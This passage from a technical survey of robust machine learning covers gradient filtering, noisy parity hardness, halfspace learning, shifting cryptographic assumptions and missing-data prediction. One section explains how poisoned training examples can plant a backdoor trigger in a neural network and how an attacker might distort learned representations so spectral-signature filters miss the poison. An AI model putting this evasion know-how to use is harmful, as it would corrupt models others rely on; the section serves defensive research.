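If the gradients of clean records have bounded variance in every direction, this procedure finds parameters at which the true average gradient has length of order √η. For a convex loss, which has no local minima other than the global one, these parameters are usually close to the best. The guarantee is weaker for neural networks, because the gradient can also be small at a mediocre solution. A faster version trains normally until progress stops, applies the filter to the gradients once, and resumes training on the records that remain.

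Linear regression, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of the inputs, shows how the assumption about variance comes in. Let β be the true weights, w the current ones and e the noise in the output. The gradient for one record is

2((w − β) · x − e)x.

The variance of the gradients depends on how far the estimate w is from the true coefficients β, so a poor starting point makes the gradients noisy and the filter less accurate. Diakonikolas and Kane solve this by repeating the procedure. If w starts within a distance R of β, with R above 1, one run brings it to within order √η·R, where η is the fraction of corrupted records. If η is small enough, the distance shrinks with every run until it is of order √η. The argument requires inputs with bounded fourth moments and enough variation in every direction. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) covers Gaussian inputs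 with an unknown covariance matrix. Its fast algorithm needs about d/η⁴ records in d dimensions and reaches an error of order σ√(ηκ), where σ is the size of the noise and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest variance of the inputs.

These sample sizes limit what the theory can guarantee for large models. With ten million parameters and η at 1 percent, d/η is a billion records. The bound can be much smaller if the gradients vary mainly along a few directions, but researchers have to show this for each model.

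Training data may be corrupt and also differ from the data the model is later used on. Distributionally robust optimization addresses this difference by minimizing the model's worst-case loss over all distributions within a distance ρ of the training distribution. On corrupt data this can make the model worse, because some versions give extra weight to extreme records, which may be false. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) gave the first efficient method with a proven guarantee for both problems together.

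The analysis treats corruption of the training data separately from the later shift in distribution. An adversary corrupts a share η of the training records. The analysis measures the later shift from the clean distribution, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Some earlier proposals instead drew one large set of possible distributions around the corrupt data, which could make the guarantee worse in high dimensions.

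This method applies to models that predict from a weighted sum w · x, with a convex loss whose slope never exceeds some ζ. For these models, the loss on the worst distribution equals the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the size of w, so the algorithm doesn't have to search over distributions. Each update of w then depends on the data only through a weighted average of the inputs. The bound on the slope limits the weights, so the algorithm can estimate this average robustly. With about d/η records, the resulting loss is within order ‖w*‖σζ√η of the best possible, where w* is the optimal model and σ² bounds the variance of the inputs. The method does not cover squared error, because its slope is unbounded and a small Wasserstein shift can make the expected loss infinite.

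### Filtering what a neural network has learned

Filtering raw images or text makes little sense, because the average of a million photographs, for example, is not useful. A defence called spectral signatures instead applies the same idea to a network's internal representations, the lists of numbers that a late layer computes for each input. In a well-trained network these numbers reflect what the input means, so poisoned examples, such as pictures of dogs that an attacker has labelled "cat", should lie in a different direction from real cats. The defence computes the directions in which the representations vary most and flags the training examples that lie far from the average along them.

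The filter's guarantee does not carry over to representations learned by a neural network, because it assumes that the adversary cannot move the honest points. A network learns its representation from the whole training set, including the poison, so an attacker can also influence where the honest examples lie. Hopkins and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to distort the representation until poisoned and clean examples no longer differ geometrically. The variance would then look normal in every direction, and the filter would not remove the poisoned examples. They describe defending against such attacks as an open problem.

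Even with an undistorted representation, the filter might not prevent an attacker from planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The filter stops once the remaining false records can no longer move the average by much. This is enough for estimating the average, but an attacker can plant a backdoor without moving it. A few remaining poisoned examples may be enough to teach the network to respond to the trigger.

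## Which robust answers can be computed in reasonable time?

A dataset can contain enough information to identify the right rule even when no known algorithm could find it in a human lifetime. The standard example is learning a parity. Suppose every machine in the factory has 1,000 on-off settings, and a machine is faulty exactly when an odd number of certain critical settings are on. The learner sees each machine's settings and label and must work out which settings are critical.

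The critical settings are easy to find when the labels are correct. Let sᵢ be 1 if setting i is critical and 0 otherwise, and let 1 stand for "faulty" and 0 for "sound". Each record gives an equation in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. If the settings are random, slightly more than 1,000 records almost certainly determine all 1,000 unknowns. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations to cancel unknowns, solves the system in about a second.

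If random classification noise flips 10 percent of the labels, the data still determine the answer. On random inputs, any wrong set of settings mislabels exactly half of the machines, so it disagrees with about half of the recorded labels, while the true set disagrees with about a tenth. By the Hoeffding argument for finite classes, about 8,700 records are enough for ERM to pick the true set with 99 percent probability. But there are 2^1000 possible sets, or about 10^301, and nobody knows how to find the best one without an enormous search.

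### Why elimination fails on noisy labels

Take a machine type with only three settings, of which the first and third are critical. Three records might give these equations:

- s₁ + s₂ = 1
- s₂ + s₃ = 1
- s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Adding the first and last equations gives s₃ = 1, adding the last two gives s₁ = 1, and adding all three gives s₂ = 0. If noise flips the last label to 1, the same additions give s₃ = 0, s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1, and every setting is wrong. This false solution fits all three records, so the error can't be detected from them.

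A sum of k equations is wrong when an odd number of its labels are wrong, which happens with probability

½ − ½(1 − 2η)^k.

The learner can form many such sums and take a majority, but the number it needs grows with 1/(1 − 2η)^(2k). This is the factor from the section on wrong labels, raised to the power k. With η at 10 percent:

| Equations added | Probability that the sum is wrong | Factor 1/(1 − 2η)^(2k) |
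|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 18% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 29.5% | 6 |
| 8 | 41.6% | 36 |
| 16 | 48.6% | 1,260 |
| 32 | 49.96% | 1.6 million |

With 1,000 unknowns, elimination adds together about 500 equations to solve for each one, and each answer is no more reliable than a coin toss. The learner could instead keep picking sets of 1,000 records until all the labels in a set are correct, but this succeeds only about once in 6 × 10^45 attempts.

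Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a better method around 2000. It looks for pairs of records that agree on a whole block of settings, so that adding them cancels the block. With eight blocks of 125 settings, seven rounds of additions leave a single block, and each remaining sum combines only 128 records. But finding enough pairs that agree on 125 settings takes about 2^125 records, or 4 × 10^37. With the best choice of blocks, the time for n settings grows roughly as 2^(n/log n). *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the fastest known algorithm and any improvement as a potential breakthrough.

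The search is shorter if only k of the n settings are critical, but it is still long. There are 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose 10 settings out of 1,000. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise (extended abstract)* (Chen, Shu and Zhou, 2025) gives an algorithm that runs in time of order (ηn/k)^k, up to a constant raised to the power k, where η is the noise rate. It improves on earlier methods when η is between k/n and √(k/n), or between 1 and 10 percent in this example.

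### Algorithms that use only averages

Unlike elimination, which combines individual records, most learning methods use only averages over many records. In the 1990s, Michael Kearns modeled these methods as statistical query (SQ) algorithms. An SQ algorithm submits a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the distribution to within a tolerance τ. In practice, a program estimates this average from about 1/τ² records. Gradient descent, least-squares regression and the filter for estimating averages all fit this description.

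SQ algorithms tolerate random classification noise for a simple reason. With labels written as 1 and −1, any query has the form φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x), where a(x) is the mean of φ(x, 1) and φ(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. Wrong labels do not affect the first part. In the second part, the noisy label ỹ has the opposite sign with probability η, so

E[ỹ·b(x)] = (1 − η)E[y·b(x)] − ηE[y·b(x)] = (1 − 2η)E[y·b(x)].

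When each label is flipped with probability η, dividing by 1 − 2η recovers the clean average. The division magnifies sampling error, so the learner needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many records. Every fast statistical query (SQ) algorithm for clean labels therefore yields a fast algorithm for randomly flipped ones. Under Massart noise, the factor 1 − 2η(x) varies with the input, so the learner cannot divide it out.

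Parities are hard for every SQ algorithm. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squared correlations between b(x) and all 2^n parities therefore add up to at most 1, and at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation larger than τ with b(x). For all the others, zero is an acceptable answer to the label-dependent part of the query. With a tolerance τ of 0.001, each such answer rules out at most a million of the 10^301 candidates.

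This SQ lower bound is proved without relying on unproved assumptions, but it applies only to SQ algorithms. The proof doesn't use noise, so the bound also holds for parities with correct labels, which elimination solves in a second. Elimination is not an SQ algorithm because it relies on the exact labels of individual records, which is also why it fails when some labels are wrong. The method of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman is not an SQ algorithm either, but it works on noisy labels and is faster than the SQ bound allows, though still very slow. An SQ lower bound for a noisy problem is therefore good evidence that the problem is hard, but it does not prove that a fast algorithm is impossible. We have this kind of evidence that fast algorithms cannot remove the factor √log(1/η) from the error in estimating a Gaussian mean.

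### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier, or halfspace, predicts the sign of w · x − t, where x is a list of d measurements, w holds their weights and t is a threshold. Finding a good one is easy or intractable depending on the noise and the inputs. The table lists what is known, largely following the summary by Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026) in *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise*. Error is measured against the recorded labels, and "hard" means that a lower bound, either for SQ algorithms or under an unproved assumption, rules out polynomial time.

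| Labels | Any inputs | Gaussian inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Random noise | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Massart noise, rate at most η_max | Polynomial time for an error of η_max + ε; hard to do better | Polynomial time if t = 0; otherwise about d^(log(1/ε)) |
| Agnostic noise | Hard to do better than guessing | About d^(1/ε²) for the lowest error plus ε; polynomial time for a constant multiple of the lowest error |

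Blum and three colleagues found a fast algorithm for random noise in 1996. Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos found one for Massart noise in 2019, but its guarantee can be weak. Suppose that 5 percent of machines are difficult to label, and that a technician mislabels 40 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. The best linear classifier then disagrees with only about 3 percent of the labels, but the fast algorithm guarantees only that its classifier disagrees with no more than 40 percent. Rajai Nasser and Stefan Tiegel proved in 2022 that no fast SQ algorithm can guarantee an error rate below η_max, which is 40 percent in this example, even when the best classifier is almost perfect.

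Agnostic noise is harder to handle. Amit Daniely showed in 2016 that, under an assumption about random constraint problems, no polynomial-time algorithm does noticeably better than guessing, even if some linear classifier agrees with 99 percent of the labels. This includes algorithms whose output is not a linear classifier.

These proofs use input distributions built to hide the classifier, and assuming Gaussian inputs rules those distributions out. The threshold matters for Massart noise because a classifier that labels almost every machine as sound has few informative records near its boundary. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that the running time for this case, about d^(log(1/ε)), has a matching statistical query (SQ) lower bound.

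### Fitting a polynomial instead of a rule

The main technique for agnostic noise comes from Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, so the learner instead finds the polynomial p of degree at most ℓ that minimizes the average of |p(x) − y|. This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The learner then picks a cut-off between −1 and 1 and predicts "faulty" wherever p(x) exceeds it.

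To see why this works, let c be the best rule in the class and let q be a polynomial of degree ℓ that differs from c by at most ε on average. With a cut-off chosen at random, the probability of contradicting the label y at x is at most |p(x) − y|/2. Some cut-off therefore contradicts at most a share ½E|p(x) − y| of the labels. Since p fits the labels at least as well as q does,

½E|p(x) − y| ≤ ½E|q(x) − y| ≤ ½E|c(x) − y| + ½E|q(x) − c(x)|.

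The first term on the right is the share of labels that contradict c, because |c(x) − y| is 2 for those labels and 0 for the others. The second term is at most ε/2. The polynomial therefore does nearly as well as the best rule, although the learner never finds that rule.

The difficulty is the number of coefficients, which is about 4.6 million for a polynomial of degree 4 in 100 measurements. A linear classifier jumps abruptly from −1 to 1, and approximating this jump to within ε on Gaussian inputs takes a polynomial of degree about 1/ε². If the constant factor is 1, an ε of 10 percent requires degree 100, which means about 10^59 coefficients for 100 measurements. For any fixed ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of measurements d, but the method is practical only for rules that polynomials of very low degree can approximate. A parity of k settings requires degree k, so the method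 does not help with large parities.

### From wrong labels to forged inputs

The argument above fails under strong contamination, because the polynomial q has to be close to c only where clean inputs are common. An adversary who can forge inputs can place them where low-degree polynomials take very large values, and a few such records can dominate the fit. For years, theorists widely believed that low-degree approximation protected only against wrong labels.

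Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos, Kevin Tian and Arsen Vasilyan disproved this in 2025 with a method called iterative polynomial filtering. It extends the filter for averages, which looks for a direction with too much variance, to polynomials:

1. Among polynomials of degree at most ℓ, find one whose average square is much larger on the received data than clean inputs would allow. The average square is a quadratic function of the coefficients, so this is again an eigenvector problem.
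2. Delete records on which the square is so large that clean data would contain far fewer of them.
3. Repeat until no such polynomial remains, then fit a polynomial to the surviving records and their labels.

For example, the fourth power of a standard bell-curve variable averages 3. If 1 percent of the records lie at x = 10, that average rises by about 100, while the variance only doubles. The filter finds the polynomial x² and deletes these records.

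The guarantee requires the clean inputs to be hypercontractive, meaning that low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their typical size. Gaussian inputs and independent random bits have this property. Filtering gives error 2η + ε, the best possible for a deterministic hypothesis.

In 2026, Klivans and colleagues reduced this to η + ε, the optimum for randomized hypotheses, without the ERM oracle that their more general algorithm needs. The learner needs a clean unlabeled sample of inputs, and polynomials must approximate the rules in average squared error. Some running times are below, where Õ omits logarithmic factors.

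| Rules | Clean inputs | Time for error η + ε |
|---|---|---|
| One linear classifier | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(1/ε²) |
| Intersections of k linear classifiers | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(log(k)/ε²) |
| Any function of k linear classifiers | Gaussian or uniform bits | d^Õ(k²/ε²) |
| Any function of k linear classifiers | Log-concave with light tails | d^Õ(k⁵/ε⁶) |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform bits | d^O(log(s/ε)) |
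| Monotone functions | Uniform bits | d^Õ(√d/ε) |

Log-concave distributions are a broad family of distributions, each with a single peak. A function is monotone if turning a setting on can change a machine from sound to faulty but never from faulty to sound. For monotone functions, the exponent in the running time grows with the number of settings, so the running time is not polynomial even for a fixed ε. All earlier efficient algorithms for this problem had an error of at least 2η + ε, even for a single linear classifier on Gaussian inputs.

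The same work shows that, for Gaussian inputs or uniform bits, any natural class that SQ algorithms can learn efficiently when an adversary chooses which labels to change (agnostic noise) is also efficiently learnable when the adversary forges whole records (strong contamination). Earlier SQ lower bounds had shown that an efficient SQ algorithm for agnostic noise exists only if low-degree polynomials approximate the rules in the class in average absolute error. Klivans and colleagues prove that such an approximation yields one in squared error, with a higher degree, which allows their learner for strong contamination to be used.

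The degree rises from ℓ to order ℓ²/ε⁴, so a running time of about d^ℓ becomes d^(ℓ²/ε⁴). With ℓ = 4 and ε at 10 percent, the exponent grows from 4 to 160,000, even if the constant factor in the exponent is 1. The running time is still polynomial in d for a fixed ε, but too long for practical use. For rules whose labels seldom change when the input shifts slightly, a separate analysis gives running times that nearly match those for agnostic noise, and most of the table relies on it.

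This theorem is consistent with the result of Blanc and colleagues, who constructed artificial classes that fast algorithms can learn under malicious noise but not under strong contamination, even at a much lower level. The theorem requires an SQ learner that tolerates any choice of wrong labels, whereas the fast learner for those classes handles forgeries placed at random.

### What the hardness results assume

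Apart from SQ lower bounds, the hardness results are conditional. Their proofs convert a fast learner into a fast algorithm for some other problem, so the results are only as reliable as the belief that the other problem is hard. Several of these beliefs were challenged in the autumn of 2026.

| Assumption | Learning results that depend on it | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | SQ lower bounds | Proved, for SQ algorithms only |
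| P ≠ NP | ERM for linear classifiers takes more than polynomial time | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Time needed to find a large-margin linear classifier | False |
| Learning with errors, unstructured lattices | Hardness of linear classifiers under Massart and agnostic noise | Intact at standard noise levels |
| Learning with errors, structured lattices | Mostly cryptography | Broken asymptotically by a quantum algorithm for low ranks |
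| Parity with noise | Sparse parity problems, and learning results based on them | Intact |
| Random constraint problems | Hardness of linear classifiers under agnostic noise | Intact, and partly a consequence of parity with noise |

3-SAT is the problem of choosing values for n true-or-false variables so that they satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving it takes time exponential in n in the worst case. Anthropic and OpenAI both posted refutations in October 2026, which Cook describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (2026). Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) is about a simpler refutation that followed a month later.

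One of the affected results, from 2019, is by Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Pasin Manurangsi. It concerns linear classifiers with a margin γ, a gap around the boundary that contains few records. Their algorithm outputs a linear classifier whose error is within 1 percent of the best for that margin, plus ε, in time poly(d/ε) · 2^Õ(1/γ²). Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, they also proved that any algorithm that outputs a linear classifier with an error within a constant factor of the best needs time of about 2^((1/γ)^(2 − o(1))), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero. This bound never covered algorithms that may output other kinds of rules, and some of those algorithms are faster. The 2019 algorithm still works, but the proof that it is nearly optimal among algorithms that output a linear classifier no longer holds.

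This does not produce a faster learner, because the proof converts learners into 3-SAT algorithms, not the reverse. The bound may also be easy to restore, since it would be enough to assume that 3-SAT takes time 2^(n^(1 − o(1))). This weaker assumption is compatible with the saving in Smart (2026), *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, which ChatGPT wrote under Nigel Smart's direction. There, the method behind the refutation reduces the exponent only by a factor of the form √log.

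Learning with errors (LWE) resembles parity with noise, but its arithmetic is modulo a large number q, and every equation has a small error, whereas in parity with noise a few labels are completely wrong. LWE is hard if certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. Cryptographers often use structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make encryption more efficient.

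On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released a quantum algorithm for some of these structured lattices. It applies to module lattices over power-of-two cyclotomic rings, according to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026). For a lattice of rank k, which has k structured components of degree n each, the algorithm takes time n^(poly(k) · log n). For a fixed k this is quasi-polynomial, far below exponential. Aaronson's *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) concludes that the structured versions of LWE no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while the generic version is "apparently still standing". In a later update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Aaronson adds that the time is also exponential in a polynomial of k, so the practical effect may depend on whether anyone can improve that part.

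Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the encryption standards use degrees of 256 to 1,024, far too small for the algorithm to be useful. An impractical algorithm can still refute lower bounds in learning theory, however, because those bounds concern growth rates. But the hardness proofs for linear classifiers under Massart and agnostic noise use unstructured lattices. CIRG reports that Anthropic found no better attack on these, quantum or classical, and that some of its other findings strengthen the case for their security. Even a bound based on structured lattices would still hold for learners on ordinary computers, since Anthropic found no improved classical attack on mainstream systems of either type.

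*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, September 2026) solves unstructured LWE in time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) in two cases: when q is polynomial in n and the errors are smaller than any power of n, or when the errors are polynomial and q is larger than any polynomial. The standard reduction from lattice problems uses errors of at least about √n, usually with a polynomial q, and that combination is outside both cases. Hu's algorithm is also too slow to contradict the assumption behind the hardness proof for Massart noise, which is only that LWE takes longer than 2^(n^c) for constants c below 1.

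The lattice results do not address parity with noise. That problem became more important when Bangachev and colleagues showed how to convert ordinary parity equations into sparse ones, each involving only k of the n unknowns. Sparse equations are a type of random constraint problem, and Daniely's result on agnostic noise relies on their hardness. If ordinary parity with noise takes time of about 2^(n/log n), the sparse version takes more than polynomial time once k grows slightly faster than (log log n)². Many results that needed a separate assumption about sparse equations can now rely on the hardness of the older, better-studied problem.

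Parity with noise still has weaker theoretical support than LWE. Earlier proofs that derive its hardness from worst-case problems about error-correcting codes cover only noise rates very close to one half, where the labels contain almost no information. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extends this to rates as low as n^(−α) for any constant α below 1. Since a learner can add noise to its own data, hardness at a low rate implies hardness at every higher rate below one half, including the 10 percent in the factory example. However, the proof assumes that it is hard both to decode a code from random noise and to tell noisy codewords of its dual code from random data.

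## What can be learned when values or whole records are missing?

Records of noisy parities contain enough information to determine the answer, but nobody knows how to compute it quickly. Missing data often leave too little information to determine the answer, even though the calculation is easy.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people about their income. Of these, 800 earn $30,000 a year and 200 earn $130,000, so the average is $50,000. Nine in ten of the lower earners answer the question, but only four in ten of the higher earners do. The survey contains 720 answers of $30,000, 80 answers of $130,000 and 200 blanks. The answers average $40,000, which is $10,000 below the true average.

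A larger survey does not correct the estimate, because more respondents reduce only the sampling error. With 1,000 people, the usual 95 percent confidence interval is $40,000 plus or minus about $2,100. With 100,000 people, it narrows to plus or minus about $210 but is still centered on the wrong number.

### When the reason for the gaps does not matter

In 1976 Rubin worked out when an analyst can estimate a model's parameters without knowing why values are missing. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, restate the result. Let g_θ(x) be the probability that the model gives to a complete record x, where θ stands for the parameters of interest, such as average incomes. Let g_φ(m | x) be the probability of the pattern of gaps m, with its own parameters φ. Split x into the observed values x_o and the missing values x_m. The likelihood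 of what the analyst sees in one record is then

∫ g_θ(x_o, x_m) g_φ(m | x_o, x_m) dx_m.

If values are missing at random, the pattern of gaps depends only on recorded values. The second factor then does not change with x_m and can move outside the integral:

g_φ(m | x_o) × ∫ g_θ(x_o, x_m) dx_m.

The factor on the left does not contain θ, so the value of θ that maximizes the integral also maximizes the whole expression. The analyst can therefore leave out the missingness mechanism. The result also requires that θ and φ can vary independently, so that knowing one places no restriction on the other.

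This lets the analyst ignore the mechanism, but not the incomplete records. Suppose another survey covers 500 younger people who earn $30,000 on average and 500 older people who earn $70,000 on average. Ninety percent of the younger people and half of the older people state their income, and within each age group, whether people answer is unrelated to their income. The 700 answers average about $44,300. But the average within each age group is right, and all 1,000 people gave their age, so weighting the two groups equally gives the correct $50,000. Deleting the 300 incomplete records would remove the evidence that half the population is older.

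For many models the integral has no simple formula, and the usual tool is then the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm of 1977. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) counts it among the most influential methods in the field. Each round uses the current parameters to compute how likely each possible missing value is, then re-estimates the parameters from the completed records, weighting each possible completion by its probability. The likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is only locally best.

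Whether the mechanism matters also depends on how the analyst uses the estimates. In *Missingness-MDPs*, Wendland, Zubia and colleagues (2026) consider a doctor who treats a patient over time and sometimes lacks a measurement such as heart rate. They assume the doctor knows how the illness progresses. If measurements are missing at random, the doctor can update beliefs about the patient's current state without knowing the probabilities that measurements are missing, because these cancel in Bayes' rule. Planning treatment does require those probabilities, because a good plan depends on how much the doctor will be able to observe later.

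### Best guesses distort the data

Many analysts fill in the missing values and then treat the dataset as complete, instead of maximizing a likelihood. *Predicting missing values* (Van Buuren, 2026) shows that filling each gap with the most accurate prediction from the recorded values biases most of what the analyst might want to estimate. Van Buuren simulated samples of 1,000 records in which two fully recorded inputs explained a fifth of the variance of a third variable, then deleted half of that variable's values at random given the inputs. He filled the gaps with either the best prediction or the best prediction plus random noise.

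| Quantity | Complete data | Best prediction | Prediction plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.04 | 0.83 | 1.04 |
| Share above the original 90th percentile | 10.0% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Correlation with the first input | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Slope when the filled variable predicts the first input | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Mean squared error of the filling | – | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The best prediction of a person's missing value is the average for people with the same inputs. Filling in these averages leaves out the variation around them, so the filled values are too similar to each other and follow the inputs too closely. Adding random noise of the right size restores the variation, but it doubles the squared error because the noise is a second, independent deviation as large on average as the first. Both methods got the overall average right, but an analyst who chose the one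 with the smaller squared error would get the variation and the relationship with the inputs wrong.

Filling each gap only once makes the final estimates look too certain, even with added noise, because the analysis treats the filled-in values as if they were recorded. Multiple imputation, also proposed by Rubin, fills the gaps several times with different random draws, analyzes each completed dataset and combines the results. The differences between the results show how much uncertainty the gaps add. Like maximum likelihood, the standard version assumes that values are missing at random.

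### Prediction from incomplete records

A learner that only has to predict needs the best guess for records like those it will receive. Those records also have gaps, so it does not need to recover the distribution of the complete data. The gaps may even improve its predictions. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a model that estimates the risk of a severe brain injury partly from whether a patient takes anticoagulants. Patients with a brain injury are often unable to say what they take, so a missing value suggests a higher risk.

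Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have such an injury. Of these, 120 cannot report their medication, compared with 80 of the other 800. The risk of injury is 60 percent for patients whose medication entry is blank and 10 percent for the rest. Filling in the blanks without recording where they were discards this difference.

The best prediction for a record with observed values x_o and missingness pattern m is E[Y | x_o, m], the average outcome among records that share both. Each pattern may need its own formula, and d inputs allow up to 2^d patterns, which is about a million for 20 inputs. Fitting a separate model for each pattern works for any missingness mechanism if each pattern has enough records, but most patterns would have few or none.

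### Almost any filling works in the limit

Josse and colleagues showed that filling the gaps with a constant, such as the average, can lead to the best possible predictions. Statisticians advise against this because it distorts the distribution even more than filling the gaps with predicted values does. One of the paper's examples shows why it can still work for prediction. An input X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcome is X² plus noise, and half of the inputs are missing completely at random. When X is missing, the best prediction is the average of X², which is 1/3. A model trained only on complete records would receive the average input, 1/2, and predict (1/2)² = 1/4.

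A model trained on the filled data does better. Many of its training records have an input of exactly 1/2, and their outcomes average 1/3, so it learns to predict 1/3 for that input. An observed input almost never equals exactly 1/2, so this value works as a code for "missing". The code keeps its meaning only if the user fills gaps with the same constant in training and in use.

Josse and colleagues proved the result for values missing at random, where the chance of a gap depends only on inputs that are always recorded. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) extended it in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* to every missingness mechanism, to gaps in any or all of the inputs, and to almost every smooth rule for filling them. The method trained on the filled-in data must be universally consistent, meaning that its error approaches the lowest possible for any distribution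 as the sample grows.

The proof is geometric. With three inputs, a complete record can lie anywhere in three-dimensional space. If a fixed rule fills in the third input from the other two, all records that were missing the third input lie on one surface. Records that were missing the second input, filled in by their own rule, lie on another. For almost every choice of rules, two such surfaces cross only along a curve, and a random record has zero probability of falling on that curve. A flexible enough learner can therefore determine from a filled record which values were missing and apply the right formula for that pattern.

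This theorem is weaker than the PAC guarantees of earlier sections because it does not give the number of records needed for an error of ε. It also fails for simple models. Even if the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs, the best predictor on constant-filled data can consist of 2^d different linear pieces, which one linear regression cannot represent.

With finite data, the difficulty comes from jumps in the ideal prediction. In the example, the ideal prediction is close to 1/4 for inputs just above and below 1/2 but 1/3 at exactly 1/2. Learning a function with such jumps generally takes more records than learning a smooth one. Filling the gaps more carefully does not remove the jumps. Le Morvan and colleagues consider filling each gap with its exact expected value given the recorded inputs. If some records are complete, either the original formula for complete data is already optimal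 on the filled data, as it is for linear formulas, or no continuous function is optimal.

However, the jumps may do little harm in practice. In simulations with 50 inputs, half of the values missing and 100,000 training records, a neural network that received the exact expected values came close to the best possible error, even though it could represent only continuous functions. Nobody has these exact values for real data. Among the methods a practitioner could use, a network that learned to fill the gaps and predict the outcome at the same time was the most accurate in every setting.

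### What better imputation adds

Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, measured how much predictions improve when missing values are filled in more accurately. They used 19 real datasets and deleted 20 or 50 percent of the values completely at random, which is the easiest case for imputation. They combined four imputation methods with three predictors: a simple neural network, a larger one called SAINT, and XGBoost, which adds up many decision trees. They scored both the imputations and the predictions by R², the share of variance explained.

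Raising the R² of the filled-in values by 0.1 usually raised the R² of the predictions by 0.01 or less, and the gain was smaller for more powerful predictors. For XGBoost with 50 percent of values missing, replacing the worst filling with the best raised the filling's R² by about 0.3 but the predictions' R² by only 0.0075. When values were missing not at random, accurate filling helped even less, and it slightly hurt the two stronger predictors unless their inputs also marked which values were missing.

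Le Morvan and Varoquaux found it more reliable to add a yes-or-no input for each variable that recorded whether its value was missing. These indicators usually improved predictions even when the gaps were completely random and so contained no information about the outcome. Shuffling the indicators within each record, which preserved the number of gaps but not their location, removed the benefit. The indicators probably work as switches for the jumps, so the network does not have to learn where they occur.

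Both this study and van Buuren's show that filling in missing values accurately is a poor goal in itself. Estimating a correlation requires filled-in values with the right amount of noise, while a flexible predictor mainly needs its input to mark which values were observed.

### Two targets for a prediction

Rubin's theory requires values to be missing at random, but the theorem on filling and predicting does not. Catoire and colleagues explain the apparent conflict by separating two probabilities that a model might aim for:

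- the probability of the outcome given the observed values, Pr(Y | x_o);
- the probability of the outcome given the observed values and the pattern of gaps, Pr(Y | x_o, m).

A missingness-unconditional risk is based only on the observed values, while a missingness-conditional risk also takes into account which values are missing. In one example, a patient with no recorded medication has an unconditional risk of brain injury of 20 percent and a conditional risk of 60 percent. The two risks are equal if the pattern of missing values adds no information about the outcome beyond that in the observed values.

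A model can learn the probability of the outcome given the observed inputs and the pattern of missing ones under any missingness mechanism for the inputs, because every training record contains both its observed values and its pattern. Separate models for each pattern estimate this probability, as does a flexible model trained on data with a constant filled in for missing values. Even a model trained only on complete records is right for future complete records, whatever caused the gaps in the others.

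The unconditional probability is harder to learn. It averages over all patterns, so the learner has to know how the outcome relates to an input even in records where that input is missing, and this relationship can't be observed there. Maximum likelihood and multiple imputation solve this by assuming values are missing at random. Catoire and colleagues prove that a somewhat weaker condition is enough. Whether inputs are missing may depend on the observed inputs and the outcome, but not on the missing inputs. The analyst then has to train only on records with a known outcome, and the gaps in the outcome have to meet two further independence conditions.

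The conditional probability gives more accurate predictions as long as the causes of the gaps stay the same. Suppose the hospital stops asking patients and instead looks up their medication in a pharmacy database that lacks a random fifth of the population, so a blank no longer indicates an injury. The old model still assigns a risk of 60 percent to patients with a blank and 10 percent to the others, though the risk in both groups is now 20 percent. A model of the unconditional probability would remain correct. Catoire and colleagues call this change missingness shift and note that it can arise, for example, when researchers take extra care to collect more complete training data than will be available in routine use.

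Their test on real data is less informative than their theory. They predicted severe injury in 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, 37.5 percent of whom lacked at least one input. Blood oxygen data were missing for 33 percent of the severely injured and 14 percent of the others, so the gaps had predictive value. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Separate models for each pattern of missing inputs scored 0.165, multiple imputation 0.228, and multiple imputation with gap indicators 0.299. But predicting 21.7 percent for everyone, the actual rate of severe injury, would score 0.170. The separate models barely beat this and both imputation methods did much worse, which suggests a problem with the fitted models as well as the choice of target.

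### Prediction intervals

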